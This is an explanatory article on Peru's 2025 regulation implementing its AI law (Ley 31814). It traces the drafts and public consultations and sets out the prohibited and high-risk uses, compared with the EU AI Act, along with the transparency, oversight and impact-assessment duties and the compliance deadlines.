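# Peru's 2025 regulation implementing its artificial intelligence law (Ley 31814)

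## Where did the regulation come from, and how did it change between the 2024 drafts and the final text?

Peru has had a law on artificial intelligence since July 2023. Law 31814 is short and mostly meant to promote AI. It sets an aim, lists principles and names a responsible authority. The detailed rules came 26 months later, in a regulation that President Dina Boluarte approved through Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM. The president and ministers issue supreme decrees, which rank below laws passed by Congress. The Regulation bans some uses of AI, attaches conditions to others, and sets compliance deadlines for public bodies and companies.

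El Peruano's *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025) restates the core of the law in its recitals. The law aims to promote AI as part of the country's digital transformation, putting the person and human rights first, to further economic and social development. Article 4 makes the office of the prime minister (PCM), through its digital secretariat (SGTD), the national authority that directs, evaluates and supervises the use of AI. The law's preliminary title adds six principles: risk-based security standards, participation by many kinds of actor, internet governance, digital society, ethical development of responsible AI, and privacy.

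A hospital or a bank could not work out from the law what it had to do. The law listed no forbidden systems and set no deadlines. It also did not state expressly whom it covered, as Anaís Zavala Huayzara, a regulation specialist at the SGTD, acknowledged before Congress's science committee in April 2025. The law's only final provision left the rest to a regulation that the executive had to write. Zavala's account, in the transcript of the Congreso de la República's *16.ª Sesión Ordinaria* (2025), is the fullest official description of how the Regulation took shape.

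Peru was still early to legislate on AI. At the same session, Sofía Fernández Bonaudi of Niubox, a technology regulation consultancy, presented a count of 109 Latin American AI bills up to November 2024. Three had passed, all in Peru.

### The basic terms

Article 6 of the final text distinguishes three roles. A developer is any person, company or public body that designs, programs or trains an AI system. An implementer integrates or deploys one in a productive or operational process. A user is a natural person, other than the developer or implementer, who interacts actively or passively with the finished system to get a result. If a software firm builds a credit-scoring model and a bank puts it into its loan app, the firm is the developer, the bank is the implementer, and the customer who applies through the app is the user.

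The rules depend on what an AI system is used for and how badly that use could hurt people, and they get stricter as the possible harm grows. The European Union's AI Act, which Peru's drafters used as their main reference, works the same way. The final text prohibits some uses, allows high-risk uses under conditions, and classes all other uses as acceptable risk.

### Two consultations and a refused exemption

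The PCM opened the first consultation on 2 May 2024 with Ministerial Resolution 132-2024-PCM, which El Peruano's *Disponen la publicación del proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814* (2024) reproduces. Anyone could comment for 30 calendar days, until 1 June. Zavala counts about 1,000 contributions, which the SGTD used to write a second draft.

The SGTD then asked the commission in charge of regulatory quality for an exemption from the regulatory impact analysis, a study of a rule's likely effects that Peruvian ministries normally have to carry out before they adopt the rule. The commission refused because the new draft applied to the private sector as well as to the state.

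The SGTD issued a new version of the draft on 19 November 2024 and took comments from 25 November to 6 December, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Peru*, an entry in an online policy tracker. The comment period lasted 12 days, compared with 30 in the spring, but it drew more than 2,300 contributions from civil society, academics, public bodies and the private sector. Zavala told Congress that the SGTD had accepted more than 60% of them wholly or in part. That figure is the secretariat's own and combines full and partial acceptance, so it gives little idea of which contributors got which changes.

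The November draft confirmed the SGTD as the national authority, responsible for promoting AI, proposing rules, approving guidelines and giving technical assistance. It also kept companies within scope. Zavala defended that choice by arguing that Law 31814 is meant to put people at the centre, and that the state cannot protect human rights in only one sector.

The text changed substantially again after the second consultation. The version Zavala described in April 2025 put more emphasis on promotion, innovation and financing. It assigned AI tasks to existing posts in public bodies, such as the personal data officer, and did not require companies to create new posts. It offered official recognition to encourage companies to adopt codes of conduct and assess the impact of their systems. Zavala also said that the SGTD was aligning the principles with those of UNESCO and the OECD, a group of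 mostly rich countries that Peru is trying to join.

The SGTD had sent this version to the regulatory quality commission about a week before the hearing and hoped for approval in June. The commission cleared it, but it was not published until 9 September 2025. Some secondary pages wrongly date the final text to January 2025, when Zavala was still calling it a draft at the end of April. The error may come from the date the decree took effect, 22 January 2026 (see the law firm Osterling's alert *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026).

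### The May 2024 draft

The first draft had four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, medium and low. It banned the unacceptable level, which covered subliminal or deceptive manipulation likely to cause considerable harm and two forms of social scoring (rating people's reliability from their social conduct). The high level included biometric identification, support for judges' decisions, the assessment of a person's risk of offending or reoffending, and any system without a mechanism for interpreting how it had reached a result. Read literally, the last criterion would have made many systems built on neural networks high-risk whatever their use, and the final text doesn't include it. The draft gave neither examples nor consequences for the medium and low levels.

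The draft placed most duties on the implementer, defined as anyone using an AI system except for purely personal activities. Implementers were liable for harm to fundamental rights during a system's use or development, and the liability could be civil, administrative or criminal. In a memo to clients, the Lima law firm PRCP (2024) also highlighted a requirement to put visible labels on content from generative AI. Every three months, public bodies were to send the SGTD a list of the AI systems they used or developed, giving at least each system's type, its purpose and the person responsible. The PCM would keep the list permanently online.

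### What commenters asked for, and what the final text contains

Three sets of comments from late May 2024 identify weaknesses in the draft. The SGTD's overall figures do not link individual comments to specific edits, so a match between a request and the final text does not prove that the request led to the change.

**Legal basis.** Obregón and Espinoza Chavez (2024), staff members at the telecoms regulator Osiptel, raised the most basic doubt in *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, which was that a regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements. The draft's list of unacceptable risks amounted to a set of prohibitions, and a restriction on rights has to appear in the law first. They noted the problem but did not press it. Zavala's later argument about human rights addresses a different question, whom the rules cover, and supports broad coverage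 more easily than it supports a ban. The final text still rests on Law 31814 and lists bans under six headings, up from three in the draft.

Osiptel's staff and two digital rights organisations found the draft's definition of implementer unworkable. In *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley 31814* (2024), the international group Access Now and its Peruvian partner Hiperderecho objected that nobody could tell an implementer from an ordinary user, and that the draft put duties on distributors and importers without defining either. The three roles in article 6 of the final text resolve most of these objections, though the regulation no longer covers importers and distributors. It also omits the clause on the implementer's civil, administrative and criminal liability. It keeps a general principle of accountability but leaves liability for actual harm to the rest of Peruvian law.

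Access Now and Hiperderecho were most concerned about the draft's entry on criminal profiling, which classed the practice as high-risk and so allowed it under conditions. They argued that building profiles of likely offenders from large volumes of data breaches the presumption of innocence, and that monitoring people who have served their sentences contradicts the constitutional aim of rehabilitation. They wanted the entry moved to the banned category. The final text prohibits using a profile or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime, but exempts tools that support human assessment of a crime that has already taken place.

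The two organisations got less of what they wanted on manipulation and social scoring. They wanted subliminal techniques banned whether or not harm was likely, arguing that bypassing a person's consciousness is a violation in itself. The final entry on manipulation no longer requires likely considerable harm, but the general definition of a prohibited use still refers to irreversible, significant and negative impact. They also wanted social scoring banned outright, but the final text makes it unlawful only where it leads to discriminatory or disproportionate results that violate fundamental rights. They asked for a ban on biometric recognition in public spaces for any purpose, and the final text bans it with exceptions.

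**Impact assessments.** The May draft mentioned "ethical impact studies" without explaining them. Access Now and Hiperderecho asked for human rights impact assessments before any deployment, arguing that a system's danger does not depend on whether a ministry or a company runs it. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez instead asked the SGTD to consider whether private firms could meet all the high-risk duties. The final text makes the assessment compulsory for public bodies and voluntary for companies. For the private sector, this compromise is much closer to Osiptel's concern than to the organisations' request.

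The draft gave no deadlines for adapting existing systems, and Access Now and Hiperderecho thought it was written with large companies in mind. They recommended a timetable and different obligations for different sizes of firm. The final text has a staggered timetable, with separate dates for small and micro businesses. The schedule is the main difference for small firms, since their duties do not become lighter.

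**Courts.** The two organisations noticed that the draft's article on scope left out the courts, although its high-risk list included AI support for judges. They suggested limiting the Regulation to administrative bodies and letting the judiciary write its own rules. A Lima court had been piloting an assistant called Justo to draft routine procedural orders, and by April 2025 the judiciary had another, Curia. The final text includes the judicial branch in its timetable, so the courts are within scope, but it no longer explicitly lists support for judges' decisions as high-risk. A tool that helped to decide cases might still count as high-risk under a catch-all entry for uses that threaten fundamental rights and are either likely to discriminate or hard for humans to supervise. Osiptel's staff had recommended such open-ended categories, arguing that the technology changes too fast for closed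 lists.

Access Now and Hiperderecho welcomed the first draft's quarterly list of state AI systems and wanted to turn it into a free, machine-readable register with details of each system's training data, security measures and exact tasks. The final text omits the list. Public bodies must still include their AI projects in their digital government plans, and the PCM's web page on AI is to publish information they supply, but the regulation sets no quarterly deadline or minimum content for that information. This is probably the biggest loss between the first draft and the final text for anyone outside government who wants to know which systems the state runs.

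The final text also narrows the provision on labelling AI-generated content. Visible labelling is now one of several mechanisms that those responsible for a high-risk system may use to inform its users. The final text merges the medium and low risk levels, which the two organisations had criticised as empty, into a single class of acceptable risk. It does not adopt the organisations' broadest request, which was to replace grading by risk with an approach that starts from rights.

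The third set of comments came from the Comunidad de Expertos en Inteligencia Artificial para la Educación, a group of 447 people, mostly from universities, within the MetaRed TIC Perú network. The group supported the draft and wrote mainly about schools, training and research. The table shows what happened to its main requests and to some smaller points from the other two sets.

| Request on the May 2024 draft | Who made it | Final text |
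|---|---|---|
| A basic guide to AI skills for school pupils, and certified courses for teachers | Comunidad de Expertos en Inteligencia Artificial para la Educación | Promotes responsible AI use within the national curriculum, and teacher training; no guide |
| Regional innovation laboratories | Comunidad de Expertos en Inteligencia Artificial para la Educación | Promotes laboratories in universities, institutes, research centres and companies |
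| Judging research funding by regional problems solved, not by publications | Comunidad de Expertos en Inteligencia Artificial para la Educación | Keeps the number of articles in indexed journals as the measure |
| One definition, either of AI or of an AI system | Access Now and Hiperderecho | Defines both |
| A definition of ethics in AI | Obregón and Espinoza Chavez | No definition; the SGTD must issue ethical guidelines |
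| A single set of guidelines, from the SGTD alone | Obregón and Espinoza Chavez | Public bodies may write their own if these fit the SGTD's |

### The final text and its promotional half

The published Regulation has six titles, 36 articles and six final provisions. Bans and duties are mostly in the last two titles, while articles 8 to 21 deal with governance, training, research and incentives. The most concrete incentive is the controlled testing environment, or sandbox, in article 17. This is a closed digital setting where developers can build and test AI systems before using them at scale, and where the authorities may relax or waive regulations for a given area or sector. Any developer can apply to the SGTD. Eligible subjects include algorithms for strategic sectors, tools that improve business processes, and national defence. The SGTD still has to work with other public bodies on the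 rules for selecting projects and deciding which regulations to lift. Access Now and Hiperderecho had also favoured sandboxes, but with constant supervision by the data protection authority, which article 17 does not mention. Other articles encourage small firms and start-ups to join the sandbox, allow the SGTD to open public cloud computing to researchers and students, and promote open-source communities. Much of this text promotes or coordinates activity and sets few amounts or targets. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez had asked about money for training staff, but the decree requires public bodies to pay for everything out of their existing budgets. One exception is the National Centre for Digital Innovation and Artificial Intelligence, which is to help public bodies build AI systems. Zavala told Congress that it would receive $1.4 million from an Inter-American Development Bank loan.

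## Which uses of AI does the regulation prohibit, and which does it treat as high-risk?

Articles 22 to 24 of the decree, as published in El Peruano, set out the bans and conditions. Articles 3 and 4 specify who must follow them.

Article 3 applies the regulation to public bodies, state-owned companies at every level of government, and the companies, civil society groups, academics and citizens that form part of the National Digital Transformation System, the framework through which the SGTD coordinates digital policy. Companies probably cannot avoid the regulation by staying outside that system, because the final deadline in the compliance timetable covers private-sector uses in every industry not named earlier. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Regulation governing the use of artificial intelligence in Peru*, also lists the private sector without any such condition. Article 3 has no rule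 on where a developer is based, so foreign firms with Peruvian users must work out for themselves whether the regulation applies to them.

Article 4 exempts personal use and AI for national defence and security from the Regulation. The defence and security exemption applies only if the AI complies with five of the principles in article 7: protection of fundamental rights; non-discrimination; security, proportionality and reliability; human supervision; and accountability. Privacy and transparency are also article 7 principles, but the exemption does not depend on them. Article 4 does not name anyone to check compliance. The EU AI Act attaches no such conditions when it excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so Peru's rule is stricter, at least as written.

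### Three classes of use

The regulation's risk classes are based on one sentence in Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), which promotes a risk-based approach to AI. Article 22 of the regulation defines the classes. A prohibited use has an irreversible, significant and negative impact on fundamental rights or people's wellbeing. A high-risk use creates a risk to life, dignity, freedom, physical safety or other fundamental rights, and unintended consequences count as well as the stated purpose. All other uses count as acceptable risk, although the general rules on matters such as data protection and ethics still apply. In *IA en el Perú* (2025), a report for Hiperderecho, León Pacheco points out that the government's explanatory memorandum discusses Korea, China and Canada as well as the EU's AI Act.

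The Regulation classifies uses of AI, so the same technology can fall into any class. Software that analyses faces is acceptable risk when customers use it to log in to a shop's website, high-risk when an employer uses it to read staff members' moods, and prohibited when someone uses it to guess people's religion. Because it classifies uses, the Regulation has no separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, whereas the EU AI Act does. A Peruvian company that builds five services on one model has to classify each use separately.

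In practice, a use's classification depends on the regulation's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, which do not fully match the definitions in article 22. An authority probably does not have to prove irreversible harm before treating a listed use as prohibited, because article 23 prohibits any system whose intended purpose matches an entry. Article 22 also classifies every use outside the two lists as acceptable risk, so a use that caused irreversible harm but matched no entry would not be prohibited.

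### Manipulation, lethal force and mass surveillance

Article 23 first prohibits AI that influences people's decisions by deception or manipulation. Its three examples are using subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques, exploiting the cognitive, emotional or socioeconomic vulnerabilities of particular people or groups to change their behaviour substantially, and misleading people to undermine their autonomy. The words "en especial" (especially) introduce the examples, so other methods can count too.

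It is hard to tell which kinds of persuasion this ban covers. CELE's *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), an analysis by a freedom of expression centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, cites news recommendation algorithms, targeted political advertising and chatbots that promote a position. Any of these could count as manipulation if the authority read the article broadly, and the uncertainty could discourage legitimate speech and products. CELE finds the EU's definition vague too, but it gives a regulator more criteria to check. The technique must substantially distort behaviour and lead to a harmful decision that the person would not otherwise have made.

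The EU ban also covers systems that have this effect even if nobody designed them to, whereas Peru's entry depends on the system's purpose. If a shopping app's algorithm learns by trial and error to push loans at people in financial trouble, the developer can argue under Peru's rule that nobody intended this.

The EU AI Act classes AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk (CELE describes them as banned). Peru's regulation does not list them, so a campaign tool is prohibited if it is "manipulative" and probably acceptable risk if it only persuades voters.

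The ban on autonomous lethal capacity covers systems that make decisions without human supervision and can injure or kill people "in the civil sphere". The Regulation does not define that phrase. It presumably includes a private security firm's armed drone and probably includes a police one. A military weapon that operates without human supervision is harder to classify. It fails the conditions of the defence exemption, so the Regulation applies to it, but the ban covers only the civil sphere. Oddly, the weapon would most likely be high-risk under the residual clause of article 24 rather than prohibited. The EU's list of bans has no equivalent.

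Article 23 prohibits mass surveillance that lacks a legal basis or that has, or could have, a disproportionate impact on fundamental rights. CELE regards the reference to a legal basis as a significant exception, because Peru's Congress has several times authorised surveillance practices of doubtful compatibility with human rights standards. But article 23 prohibits surveillance with a disproportionate impact even if a statute authorises it. CELE's procedural objection is stronger. CELE asks for prior judicial control and periodic review, and article 23 requires neither, so someone would have to show that the impact was disproportionate after the surveillance had begun.

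### Sensitive traits and scoring

Article 23(d) prohibits using biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to infer a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include health or disability.

The same letter prohibits scoring or classifying people or groups, from any kind of data, when this causes or contributes to discriminatory or disproportionate results that violate fundamental rights. Because the ban depends on results, it overlaps with the high-risk list, which allows credit scoring and the targeting of social programmes under conditions. For example, if a bank's credit model turned out to reject applicants from Quechua-speaking districts for no good financial reason, it could go from high-risk to prohibited after deployment, even if the model had not changed.

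### Live biometric identification

Letter e) prohibits real-time biometric identification "para la categorización" (for the categorisation) of people in public spaces. The phrase is awkward, because identifying people means establishing who they are, while categorising them means sorting them into groups. A police force could argue that the ban does not apply to cameras that compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, since these identify people without obviously categorising them. The exceptions weaken this argument, because there would be little point in exempting criminal investigations from a ban that did not cover identification. CELE reads the entry as a general ban on live identification, which seems right.

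Two exceptions follow. People may use biometric verification if its only purpose is to authenticate a digital identity. Live identification is also allowed in the preliminary investigation (the stage before formal charges) of these crimes:

- crimes against life, body and health, such as aggravated homicide, contract killing, serious injury and femicide
- crimes against liberty, including searches for missing people that help to investigate kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
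- crimes against property, such as aggravated robbery and extortion
- crimes against the public administration
- money laundering
- drug trafficking
- illegal mining
- crimes "against human dignity" and "against sexual freedom"
- crimes under Law 30077, the law against organised crime

The list covers more crimes than it names, because several entries are whole categories of crime with a few examples. For example, crimes against the public administration include bribery and embezzlement, but in Peru's Penal Code they also include violence against officials and disobeying their orders.

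The decree's entry on crimes against dignity and sexual freedom mistakenly places them in Titles XIII and XIV of the Penal Code. In Peru's *Código Penal*, Title XIII covers environmental crimes and Title XIV covers crimes against public tranquillity, which include rioting. LP's *Código Penal peruano* (2021), a legal publisher's copy of the code from April of that year, has the same headings. The drafters almost certainly meant to let investigators use live identification in cases of rape and trafficking, but if the title numbers take precedence over the names of the crimes, investigators may use it for riots instead.

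CELE warns that the authorities could justify scanning a protest if some of the people there were under investigation for a listed crime. A camera would have to process everyone's face to find those suspects. CELE also criticises the Regulation for not recognising a right to anonymity in public.

The exception in Article 23 does not require a prior court order, though other rules of criminal procedure may require one for particular measures. The article does not limit how long a search may last or how large an area it may cover, and it does not restrict the exception to police and prosecutors.

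The EU AI Act also has exceptions, and many of the crimes are the same. In CELE's summary, police may search for missing people and for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also act to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The bigger difference is that police in the EU need authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, in advance unless the case is urgent.

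Peru's ban on live identification is broader than the EU's in one respect, because it applies to everyone and not only to law enforcement. For example, a private security company watching a shopping street cannot use live identification except to check digital identities.

Neither ban covers searches of recorded footage. The EU treats these searches as high-risk. The law firm Cooley's guide to this year's amendments, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, lists both biometrics and law enforcement among the EU's high-risk areas. Peru's list includes neither, so police there who run recorded footage through the same face-matching software would face the high-risk rules only if the residual clause applied.

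### Predicting crime

Letter f) prohibits using a profile or an assessment of someone's personality to predict that they will commit a crime. The EU's version applies to predictions based *solely* on these things. Peru's omits that word, so adding a few other data points to a personality profile is less likely to exempt a system from the ban. The ban doesn't cover software that forecasts which streets will have the most burglaries, because it makes no prediction about a particular person.

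Article 23.4 allows tools that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime. The tool must rely on objective and verifiable facts directly related to existing criminal activity, and it must be transparent, auditable and supervised by a human. A program that checks a suspect's phone records against the time and place of a robbery could qualify, but one that scores a released prisoner's risk of reoffending could not, because there is no new crime to investigate.

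This paragraph applies "without prejudice to" letter e), the ban on live biometric identification, although its subject is much closer to letter f), the ban on crime prediction. The cross-reference may be a mistake, or it may be deliberate and mean that a tool for assessing suspects must still respect the biometric limits. The practical result is similar either way, since the conditions for these tools make sense only if they mark where the ban on crime prediction ends.

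Article 23 does not include some of the EU's bans. CELE points to the ban on untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. This year's amendments to the EU's list add bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Both bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

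### The high-risk list

Article 24 allows the following uses under conditions. The letters are those of the official text.

| Letter | High-risk use | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| a | Managing critical national assets that support essential services, such as energy, telecoms, health, transport, water and banking | None |
| b | Assessing children and adolescents in education: admission, learning results, level of education, and prohibited behaviour in exams | Systems that complement a teacher's assessment and do not replace it |
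| e | Determining the selection, evaluation, hiring and dismissal of workers or applicants, and setting working conditions | None |
| f | Determining access to social programmes, their order of priority or their withdrawal, and which households they target | None |
| g | Determining people's creditworthiness | Detection of financial fraud |
| h | Determining access to health services and related services that affect life and wellbeing | None |
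| i | Guiding screening, diagnosis, treatment or prognosis with a possible significant impact on health; emergency triage; assessing sensitive personal data, including health records | None |
| i, in the same paragraph | Inferring emotions at work and in educational institutions | Medical or safety reasons |
| j | Other uses that meet a two-part test | None |

A health tool is high-risk if it merely guides a diagnosis, but for jobs, social programmes and credit, the Regulation uses the verb "determinar" (determine). A recruiter could argue that software ranking 500 CVs determines nothing, because a person picks from the top of the ranking. But if the recruiter only opens the first 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 480. The Regulation does not settle whether such software is high-risk. The EU AI Act addresses this by exempting systems that do not materially influence a decision,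 unless they profile people.

The education entry applies only to minors, unlike the EU's education category, which has no age limit. It therefore doesn't explicitly cover software that monitors adult university students during exams. Its exception also gives schools wide leeway if they leave the final mark to a teacher.

The EU prohibits using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes. Peru treats this use as high-risk, with nearly the same exception, so an employer there may monitor whether staff sound cheerful on the phone if it meets the conditions for high-risk uses.

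The printed list also has faults. It jumps from b) to e), and the clause on emotions has no letter of its own and starts after a full stop in the middle of the health entry. The clause's subject and separate exception suggest that it began as an independent entry. Someone may have deleted two entries late without relettering the rest, or the gap could be a lettering mistake. There is no sign of a *fe de erratas*, the notice with which the official gazette corrects a printed rule. The faults do not change how any listed use is classified, but they make the list awkward to cite.

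### The residual clause and the courts

Letter j) covers uses not listed elsewhere that create a risk to life, physical safety, fundamental rights, freedom and dignity. They must also either carry a high probability of stigmatisation, discrimination or cultural bias, or be very difficult for humans to supervise.

The additional requirement conflicts with article 22, whose definition of high risk requires only a risk to life or rights. For example, an AI system that steers a crane on a building site could kill someone, but it does not discriminate and an operator can easily watch it. It is high-risk under article 22's definition but not under the lists, and article 22 also classifies unlisted uses as acceptable risk. The EU avoids much of this problem by treating AI safety components in many regulated products as high-risk.

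The residual clause also determines whether AI used in courts is high-risk. The EU AI Act lists AI that helps judges to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a case. Article 24 of the Peruvian regulation does not list the administration of justice, although CELE describes it as a high-risk sector in both the Act and the regulation. The regulation mentions justice in its articles on human supervision, which require such supervision for high-risk systems whose decisions could have a significant impact in that sector. The drafters evidently expected some AI systems used in courts to be high-risk. A tool that recommends sentences would probably qualify because of the danger of bias, but one that formats routine orders probably would not.

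The EU's high-risk lists specify particular kinds of decision. Peru's categories are broader, and CELE argues that they leave people unsure which systems are covered. Peru's list took effect first, in January 2026, although the duties attached to high-risk uses are being phased in. The EU has postponed its rules for the comparable list of uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

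### Asking the SGTD for a classification

Developers and implementers classify their own systems. Articles 23.3 and 24.2 let them ask the SGTD if they are unsure whether a system is prohibited or high-risk. PRCP's *Se publica el reglamento de la ley*, a memo to the firm's clients, also describes this consultation as optional for both groups.

A company might want to sell call centres software that detects stress in employees' voices. Inferring emotions at work is high-risk, but the company might argue that preventing burnout is a medical reason. If a new version also guessed from employees' voices who sympathised with a union, it would be prohibited. The company could describe the system's purpose and functions to the SGTD and ask about both versions before selling either.

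The two articles do not set a form for the request or a deadline for the reply. They do not require the company to hold back its product while it waits, or the SGTD to publish its answers, although publication would help other firms with similar products. Article 8 lets the SGTD issue binding opinions on the scope and interpretation of AI rules, but the articles on classification do not state whether a reply counts as one, so its legal force is uncertain. Only developers and implementers can make this request. A job applicant who suspects that an employer has misclassified its hiring software has to use the separate channels for alerts and complaints.

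## What must public bodies and companies do, and by when?

Articles 25 to 33 of the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025) set out what a company or public body must do once it has classified its AI system. For high-risk uses, companies and public bodies share duties on information, explanation and human oversight. Each also has its own duties, and the list for public bodies is much longer.

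### Telling people about a high-risk system

Article 25 sets a fairly modest duty of algorithmic transparency. The developer or implementer of a high-risk system must tell users beforehand, clearly and simply, the system's purpose, its main functions and the type of decisions it can make. For example, a patient entering symptoms into a hospital's emergency triage software should know before she starts that the software helps set her place in the queue.

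The article places this duty on "the developer or implementer" without specifying which. The hospital deals with the patient, so it will usually have to give the notice, but it needs the supplier's help to describe the software accurately. It would help if their contract set out each party's role.

A visible label is one optional way to inform people. The label must let the public understand in general terms what the system can and cannot do, so an "AI" icon alone would not be enough. Labelling is unnecessary where AI only supports internal administration and does not directly affect decisions about people's rights or services.

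Article 25.3 also gives the users concerned a right to an explanation when a system takes decisions that affect human rights. The explanation must cover the criteria and key factors behind the decision, in language they can follow. The decree does not list which decisions affect human rights. An office where a clerk signs every refusal probably still owes an explanation. It might argue that the clerk made the decision, since the decree refers to decisions that the system takes. But the decree also requires human oversight of many high-risk systems, so little of the right would remain if oversight cancelled it.

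Trade secrets limit the first of these duties. Article 25.1 requires information to be given in advance "while respecting" industrial and commercial secrecy, so a lender can describe what its scoring model does without publishing the formula. This exception should seldom matter, since a system's purpose and the type of decision it makes are rarely secret. It would matter more for explanations of individual results, but article 25.3, which covers those, does not repeat it. A company could still invoke Peru's general rules on trade secrets. The safest reading is probably that the company must tell a person which factors counted against them but need not disclose the exact weights.

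The SGTD is supposed to approve guidelines on algorithmic transparency, which could settle some of these points. The decree sets no deadline for them, and the SGTD does not appear to have issued any.

### Human oversight

Articles 28.11 and 31.4 impose the same oversight duty on public bodies and companies. It covers high-risk systems involved in decisions that could have a significant impact in health, education, justice, finance, or access to basic programmes and services. The staff who oversee such a system must have enough training to avoid being biased by its results. They must also be able to stop the system and to correct or overrule its decisions.

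The training requirement addresses the known tendency of human overseers to go along with a computer's recommendation when they see it first. A loan officer who can overrule scores but approves 300 a day without looking meets only half of the condition. But the decree does not require a person to review every decision, and it sets no minimum time or sample for checks.

The list of sectors omits work, although hiring and dismissal are high-risk uses. An employer can cite that omission to argue that the two conditions on staff don't apply. However, article 7 lists human supervision among the principles for all AI systems and states that human intervention is necessary to correct, modify or stop them. This principle is harder to apply than the two conditions because it lacks details, so a job applicant rejected by a factory's hiring software has weaker protection than a loan applicant rejected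 by a bank's credit model.

### Additional duties of public bodies

Many of the public-sector duties apply to every AI system a public body develops or uses, including those classed as acceptable risk. For example, a ministry whose only AI system is a chatbot that gives office hours must still comply with most of them.

Each body must approve an institutional policy on the safe, responsible and ethical use of AI that contains at least the Regulation's principles. Peru's tax authority, SUNAT (2026), approved its policy on 30 July 2026, six weeks before its deadline. Its digital government committee endorsed the policy in June and must now put it into practice and evaluate compliance. The public pensions office, ONP, also approved a policy in 2026. It applies to all staff and includes an AI management system, according to Uniandes, a Colombian university that documents public-sector algorithms.

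The ONP's management system relates to another duty, which applies to public bodies that develop AI. They must use the Peruvian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. It covers who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and how they review and correct systems. The decree does not mention certification. Because the duty concerns development, a body that only buys finished software can argue that the duty does not apply to it.

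Article 29 adds security measures for public bodies. They must manage risks, for example by encrypting data and detecting anomalies, and build privacy into a system's design by collecting as little personal data as possible. They must handle AI incidents within their existing information security system. They must also audit each system for biases and security holes before launch and periodically while it runs. The decree does not specify how often these periodic audits must take place or require an outside auditor.

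Public bodies must publish the source code of AI systems paid for with public money, under a free or open licence, on the national public software platform. This could help outsiders understand how the state's systems work, but they can often learn little from a machine-learning system's code without the trained model and the data, which article 28.8 does not mention. It is also unclear whether a ministry that buys a licence for a commercial product has "financed" that product. The duty applies "in accordance with" existing rules on public software and access to information, where a supplier would probably look for an exception.

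Before adopting AI, a public body must gather evidence of the problem it wants to solve and assemble a team from several disciplines. It must also include AI projects in its digital government plan, train its staff, and share high-value data with AI developers through the National Data Centre, within the limits of data protection law.

Some private companies may also have to follow these rules. The decree takes its definition of a public body from Peru's general law on administrative procedure, whose list includes private companies that provide public services under a state concession. The decree's timetable also refers to such companies among the public bodies. An electricity distributor could therefore have a public body's duties, though it could fairly object that the decree has a separate chapter for the private sector.

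### Duties of companies

Whatever the risk level of their AI systems, Article 31 requires companies to have clear policies and procedures on security, privacy, transparency and accountability, and to teach their staff about the risks of AI. For high-risk systems, companies must also ensure human oversight and keep an up-to-date, accessible register of how the systems work, their data sources, the logic of their algorithms and their expected social and ethical impacts.

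The decree does not specify who must have access to the register. The more plausible reading is the authorities and the company's own staff, because public access would force companies to reveal more in the register than in their notices to users, making article 25's protection of trade secrets rather pointless. Oddly, the chapter on public bodies has no equivalent requirement, so a private clinic must keep a register for its diagnostic software but a public hospital does not have to, at least under these articles.

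Under article 9, companies use public officials' AI roles as a reference when dividing up this work. In practice, much of it may go to people who already handle personal data. Morales Cáceres (2026), in *Las empresas en Perú frente a la IA*, expects the first deadline to require more involvement from companies' data protection officers.

### Impact assessments

The sectors differ most on impact assessments. Under article 30, a public body must analyse a high-risk system before developing or deploying it, to find and reduce threats to fundamental rights and ensure the system does not perpetuate inequality or bias. The body must fix any problem it finds before the final launch, for example by adjusting the model, improving the data or adding human supervision. It must document these measures in case a court or authority asks for them.

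Article 32 describes almost the same analysis for companies but makes it voluntary. A company that chooses to do the analysis must act on the risks it finds, record its findings and corrections, and keep the documents for at least three years. Article 30 sets no such minimum period for public bodies. Neither article requires anyone to publish the analysis or consult the people the system will affect.

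PRCP (2025), in a memo on AI in employment, correctly says that the assessment is mandatory for public employers but optional for private ones. Some legal commentary is less clear. Osterling's client alert, for example, lists the assessment among the private sector's obligations without mentioning that it is optional.

The voluntary model gives companies mixed incentives. An assessment can prove that a company took care, and the SGTD is to promote official recognition for companies that carry one out. But a court or authority can also use the documents as evidence, so a company that finds a bias and fixes it badly has created a record against itself that a company that never looked would not have. The register reduces this difference slightly, because even a company that skips the assessment must record the expected social and ethical impacts there.

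### The timetable

The decree took effect on 22 January 2026, but it phases in article 25 and articles 28 to 33, which set out the duties in the first two chapters of Title VI. The phase-in periods run from the day after publication, so the first group had less than eight months to comply once the decree was in force.

| Deadline | Public bodies | Companies, by sector of AI use | Smaller firms, by annual sales |
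|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2026 | Executive, Congress, courts and constitutionally autonomous bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance | |
| 10 September 2027 | Social health insurance, regional governments, public universities, state-owned companies and remaining bodies | Transport, commerce and labour | Small firms: above S/825,000 and up to S/9.35 million |
| 10 September 2028 | Municipalities of types A, B and C | Production, agriculture, energy and mining | Microbusinesses: up to S/825,000 |
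| 10 September 2029 | | All other uses | |
| None | Municipalities of types D to G, which may opt in | | |

The decree expresses the sales thresholds as 150 and 1,700 tax units. The tax unit is a reference value that the government sets each year (S/5,500 for 2026, according to SUNAT), so the thresholds in soles will change whenever it does.

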